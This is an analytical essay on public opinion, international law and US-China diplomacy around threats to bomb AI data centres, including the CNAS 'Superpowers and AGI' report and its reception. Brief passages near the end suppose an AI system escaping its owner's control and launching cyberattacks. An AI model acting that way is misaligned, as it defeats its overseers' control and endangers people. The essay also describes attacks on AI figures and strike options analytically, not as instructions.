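Americans have turned against data centres. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a poll in June in which 49 percent supported a moratorium on new ones and 16 percent opposed it. By August, 61 percent opposed new data centres in their own area, up 12 points since February and March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. New York and Texas had stopped issuing permits for large data centres.

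Fear of superintelligence probably explains little of the local opposition to data centres. Annenberg found that Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable while local opposition rose. Axios suggested that voters might want a temporary moratorium to get answers about costs, water use and who benefits. In March, seven in ten Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that they expected AI to cut jobs. Cheaper electricity or a different site might satisfy many opponents, but bombing a data centre in another country would not address their concerns.

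In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. That autumn the institute also published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The statement has collected more than 100,000 signatures, but it doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the ban.

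People can support a halt without supporting bombing. Most of the 64 percent who want a halt are presumably asking their own government to regulate companies under its own laws, with inspectors and fines. If one in four of them would also support bombing a foreign data centre, that would be 16 percent of adults.

People who don't want to stop AI could also support bombing. An American who wants the United States to build superintelligence first has a reason to favour destroying a Chinese data centre. Someone who wants a worldwide halt may oppose the same attack, because a halt needs Chinese cooperation. Polls on whether to stop AI therefore don't show which voters would support a strike, or how many.

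Opinion also varies widely between countries. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* describes a survey of voters in 15 large countries. Only 26 percent of Americans supported building more AI data centres, the lowest share, compared with about 30 percent in Britain, France and Germany, 65 percent in India and 74 percent in Nigeria. An Ipsos survey in Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI products, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese public would therefore have less sympathy for a demand to halt AI development than Americans might assume.

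### Support for striking nuclear programmes

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks ran the best-known experiments on preventive strikes and published them in 2013 as *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*. They told 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, then asked participants whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites.

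When the country was not a democracy, 53 percent of the Americans and 34 percent of the Britons supported an attack. When it was a democracy, support fell by 11 points in the United States and 13 points in Britain. Participants saw a democracy with nuclear weapons as less of a threat, and they had more moral objections to attacking one. If the same holds for AI, Western voters would tolerate an attack on a Chinese project more readily than Europeans would tolerate one on an American project.

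Support for a real strike on an AI project would probably be well below the 53 percent. The scenario gave people a firm date for the bomb and a reasonable hope that an attack would prevent it. The imaginary country also had no nuclear weapons yet, whereas China has hundreds. Voters would also have to take the danger of an unreleased AI model on trust, whereas they already know what a nuclear bomb does.

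Support was lower even for a real attack, the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A CNN poll taken afterwards found that 44 percent of Americans approved and 56 percent disapproved. Among Republicans, 82 percent approved, while 88 percent of Democrats disapproved. Given this split, an American president who bombed a data centre in China could probably count on support from much of his own party but few others, at least until China responded.

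### Rallying behind the target

A threat can make people more supportive of the thing it is meant to stop. The political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman found in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023) that American participants were less willing to back down when this meant giving in to a threat than when they faced an equivalent choice without one. They attribute this to reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when somebody tries to take it away. Americans who would vote against a data centre in their town might therefore defend it if the Chinese government threatened it.

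Leaders can't rely on a large rise in approval, though. John Oneal and Anna Lillian Bryan studied 41 American foreign policy crises between 1950 and 1985 and found an average gain of only about 1.4 points. George W. Bush's approval rating rose far more, from 51 to 86 percent, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A private warning that never leaks would produce no rally, and a vague public one might produce very little, but missiles landing on American soil would probably produce a much larger one.

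After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, crowds threw stones at the US embassy in Beijing and set fire to the consul's residence in Chengdu. The Chinese government helped organise the protests and bused in students, but it also had to worry about where the public's anger would turn next. The US government called the bombing an accident and apologised, which it could not do after a deliberate attack on a Chinese data centre. Chinese leaders who chose restraint after such an attack would have to defend that choice at home.

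### Violence by individuals

Individuals have also threatened and attacked people connected with AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group said it had already cut ties with him and was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, condemned the attack on Altman's home.

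Campaigners have practical as well as moral reasons for such statements. In a 2018 experiment, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that violence made protesters look less reasonable and reduced support for them. They later found that a radical faction's tactics can make a moderate faction look better by comparison. PauseAI might benefit from this, but only if the public can tell it apart from the radicals. That helps explain why it condemned the attack so quickly.

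Yudkowsky is the hardest case for people who want to separate state enforcement from violence by individuals, because he has called for airstrikes on rogue data centres. He has repeatedly rejected individual violence, and his distinction is reasonable. A government enforcing a treaty can publish its rules, warn violators and spare those that comply. Someone who attacks a company with a petrol bomb offers it no terms, and a competitor can carry on the work. Critics can still object that talk of human extinction, even with caveats, may lead unstable people to act on their own. There have been too few incidents to tell how often that happens, and the Indianapolis note was about data centres.

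Attacks by individuals may also make companies more secretive. OpenAI's staff were advised to take off their badges when leaving the building, and a company that worries about its employees' safety has another reason to say less about who works on what.

### What the CNAS report recommends

The clearest test of how people react to the idea of bombing data centres came in September 2026. On 27 August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is close or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It covers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases could be hard to tell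 apart if nobody can observe exactly when AGI emerges.

Stokes argues that a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, which might not be possible. He also thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley. Both judgements weaken the case for a preventive attack.

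His recommendations include creating diplomatic channels with China, tracking the performance of frontier models, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. The controversial one calls for an exercise to work out when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. The executive summary and recommendations don't mention bombing.

Stokes does discuss bombing in the body of the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But he also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that strikes would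 be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

He went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September. According to the South China Morning Post, the source for much of the later coverage, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to the policy. Some articles presented this remark and the written passage on bombing as if both came from the report.

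### From an option to a demand

The headlines went further than Stokes had. The South China Morning Post reported that someone had urged the United States to consider strikes. A week later, Collins (2026) turned this into an instruction in the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. In the headline of a German article, *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), WinFuture called bombing the data centres a crazy proposal for the United States. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, described the recommendation as "widely criticized as reckless".

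Stokes had proposed a study of whether and when to intervene, not an attack. But his critics also had a point, because officials who know what evidence would justify a strike and which weapons it would take are closer to being able to launch one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, objected to the strikes themselves, calling it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in the future.

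The headline writers also missed that Stokes favours talking to China. In a May commentary, Stokes (2026) argued for talks on military AI, partly because other countries would be watching. He wrote that successful talks would make those countries safer, and that if China walked out, Washington would look like the responsible party. An article claiming that Washington insiders want to bomb China has roughly the opposite effect on Washington's image.

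### How China responded

There is no known official Chinese reply to the CNAS report. The angriest answer came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, on 5 September. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese report, Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by striking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he did not want a war and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would deter one.

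Hu no longer runs the newspaper and doesn't speak for the government. Other Chinese commentators were milder. The news site Guancha (2026) acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but complained that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. A Shanghai broadcaster's item, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), attributed talk of an attack to American anxiety.

China's foreign ministry came closest to the subject on 14 September, when a reporter asked about American AI companies that describe Chinese AI as a threat. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that AI affects the wellbeing of all humanity and that all sides should keep its development open and inclusive, according to China.com (2026). The ministry may have thought that a formal answer to Stokes would give a think tank's idea more importance than it deserved. It was also preparing for Xi Jinping's visit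 to Washington later that month.

American experts were openly discussing which Chinese buildings to hit, and Chinese planners could start protecting those buildings even if nobody in the US government endorsed the idea. A think tank can therefore cause some of the harmful effects of a threat, such as dispersal and secrecy, without giving the government any leverage.

### Whether a threat is legal

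Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that if using force in a given situation would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. A state may therefore announce that it will defend itself if attacked, but it may not threaten to bomb a data centre if doing so would be illegal.

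A tribunal has applied this rule to a threat against a company. In June 2000, Surinamese gunboats approached an oil rig that a Canadian company was operating under a licence from Guyana, in waters both countries claimed. The crew were told to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences, and they left. In 2007 the tribunal ruled that Suriname had made an unlawful threat of force, but it awarded Guyana no money. A threatened AI developer could expect similarly late and limited help from the law.

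The UN Charter allows force if the Security Council authorises it or if a state is acting in self-defence under Article 51, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent. Their usual standard comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote after a British raid on the steamer *Caroline* that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

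That standard could cover a pre-emptive attack on an AI system that was about to disable a country's air defences, but it would hardly ever cover a preventive attack on a training run. The law also does not treat growing power as an attack. The ICJ held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that no rules limit a state's armaments except those it has accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, but a bid for dominance is not an armed attack unless somebody uses force to pursue it.

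Some lawyers would relax the test, arguing that a state may act in its last window of opportunity, when waiting would leave it unable to defend itself. This argument fits the worry about a sudden leap in AI better than Webster's formula does. But it normally assumes that the enemy has already decided to attack, and a government watching a training run may not know whether anyone has made that decision. Without that condition, every state that was falling behind could claim a right to attack the leader. In 2004 an expert panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted self-defence against imminent attacks but wanted states to take more distant dangers to the Security Council.

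The legal status of sabotage by cyberattack is less clear. Lawyers commonly ask whether its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it wrecked machinery, but split over whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. Corrupting a training run would be harder still to classify, since it might cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars without physically damaging anything.

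Once a war has begun, another body of law governs what each side may hit. Just Security examined Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres only under that law, because it binds aggressors and victims alike. Its analysts concluded that the strikes undeniably started an armed conflict between Iran and the two host countries. The Intercept (2026) asked whether companies that work closely with armed forces have made their servers lawful targets. Generally, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data centre running an army's software may qualify, though the attacker must still weigh the harm to the banks and hospitals that share it. A data centre training a model that an army might buy next year is a much more doubtful target.

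### Resolution 487

The Security Council has considered one closely comparable case. Israel defended its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". It also recognised Iraq's right to develop technology and nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. A state whose data centre was bombed would surely cite both points.

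The United States voted for the Council's resolution, which strongly condemned the raid, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Washington objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Washington held up a delivery of fighter aircraft for about two months. Israel paid no redress and faced few other consequences.

Governments agreed less about later cases. When Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, most governments kept quiet and the Council passed no resolution. After Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The next month the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and the Emirates, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law, without naming the attackers. Governments seem to have judged these attacks largely by who carried them out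 and by their own views of the target. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre would probably divide them in the same way, though they would have much more trade to lose.

### Allies, hosts and non-aligned states

An ally may welcome the result of an attack without wanting to be involved. In 1986 Britain let American bombers take off from its bases to attack Libya, but France and Spain refused to let them fly over their territory, so the bombers had to take a longer route. Yet a few days later France joined Britain and the United States in vetoing a Security Council resolution that would have condemned the raid.

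A simple example shows why this can make sense. Suppose an ally would gain 10 units from stopping a rival's AI project and an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, so the expected gain is 5. Retaliation against the ally would do 60 units of harm. If the ally stays out, the chance of retaliation is 5 percent, and it gains 2 on average. If it lends its bases, the chance rises to 25 percent, and it loses 10 on average. Hu's threat against American bases in the Asia-Pacific was aimed at this calculation, since those bases are in countries such as Japan and South Korea. An American threat against China will be less believable if Beijing expects these governments to refuse.

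States that host foreign data centres have the most to lose if such attacks become generally accepted. Hu's list of targets included American data centres in the region, so a host could be bombed in retaliation for an attack it had no part in. Hosts would probably condemn any strike and ask the owner's government for air defences, as the Emirates have sought to protect their own campus. Unlike most bystanders, they can also cut off a site's electricity or withdraw its permit. If a rival objects to one particular training run, a host could ask the owner to move the run elsewhere and keep the building for other work. The host would then no longer be involved in the dispute, although the project would continue.

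Washington and Beijing are already pressing these states to choose. In August 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to tell members of one of its AI partnerships that they could not also join rival schemes. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that every country has the right to choose its own partners and that China opposes taking sides over AI (Dong and Sun, 2026, for the state news agency Xinhua). This message appeals to governments that want both American chips and Chinese models, and an American threat to bomb Chinese data centres would make it more appealing.

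Non-aligned states would probably object to threats from either side. Many of them see advanced technology as something that rich countries try to keep for themselves, and they could cite Resolution 487 when saying so. Strong public support for data centres in India and Nigeria would push those governments to object too. But non-aligned states have as much reason as any other to fear an AI that escapes control, and they have no say in the laboratories where that might happen. Some might well support a threat if it came with an offer of inspections that applied to everyone.

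### What authorisation or an agreement would change

Security Council authorisation would make force legal and easier to justify. A 2004 study by Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter of American disputes since 1945 found that a president's approval rose by up to nine points more when the Council supported the action. Allies could also lend their bases with less embarrassment. But China and the United States, which have the leading projects, can each veto any resolution, so the Council could authorise force only against a project in another country, and only if none of its five permanent members wanted to protect it.

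A state that had signed an agreement limiting AI could not easily claim that inspectors were violating its sovereignty, and other members could respond to a breach by cutting off its chip supply or imposing sanctions. It is doubtful that they could also legally bomb it, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties and most lawyers would still look for self-defence or a Security Council resolution. A few treaties do give members a right to intervene in one another's territory. The African Union, for example, claims this right in cases of genocide, but has never used it to go to war with a member. A treaty does not bind countries that refuse to sign it, so the draft agreement by MIRI's researchers would not by itself make it legal to attack them.

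The table gives rough judgements of how governments would react to a threat of force in three situations.

| Government | Threat by one state alone | Threat with Council approval | Threat against a state that broke an agreement it had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally of the threatener | Sympathy in public, reluctance to lend bases | Likely to help | Likely to back sanctions, divided on force |
| Host of foreign data centres | Opposed, asks for protection | May close the site | Wants inspections first |
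| Non-aligned state | Opposed | Mostly accepts it | Depends on whether the rules bind the great powers too |
| Ally of the target | Strongly opposed | Embarrassed, may press the target to give way | Looks for a compromise |

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Officials planned a first formal round on AI safety for mid-September, two weeks after the row over Stokes's report. The report does not seem to have derailed the plans, though Stokes himself thought the most one could hope for was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

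At the end of Xi's state visit to the United States, on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", now calls all of it super intelligence. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the change, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government continued to call it AI, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

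The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely apart from the name. Each includes a bilateral communication channel for "incidents", but neither defines the term. If it means a cyberattack by an AI system that has escaped its owner's control, the channel could keep one country from blaming the other for an attack that neither ordered. In the hypothetical crisis between China and the United States, Chinese officials could also have used the channel to ask why an American developer had moved its chips to internal work, though the Americans would still have had to give an answer that the Chinese could believe.

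The published terms do not include the promise Mazarr has proposed, to leave each other's data centres alone. India and Pakistan, nuclear-armed rivals that distrust each other, set a precedent in 1988 when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992, through the Kargil war of 1999 and several later crises. China and the United States would have a harder time drawing up lists, because an ordinary data centre can be used to develop a frontier model, and each government would have to tell the other where its most important AI sites were.
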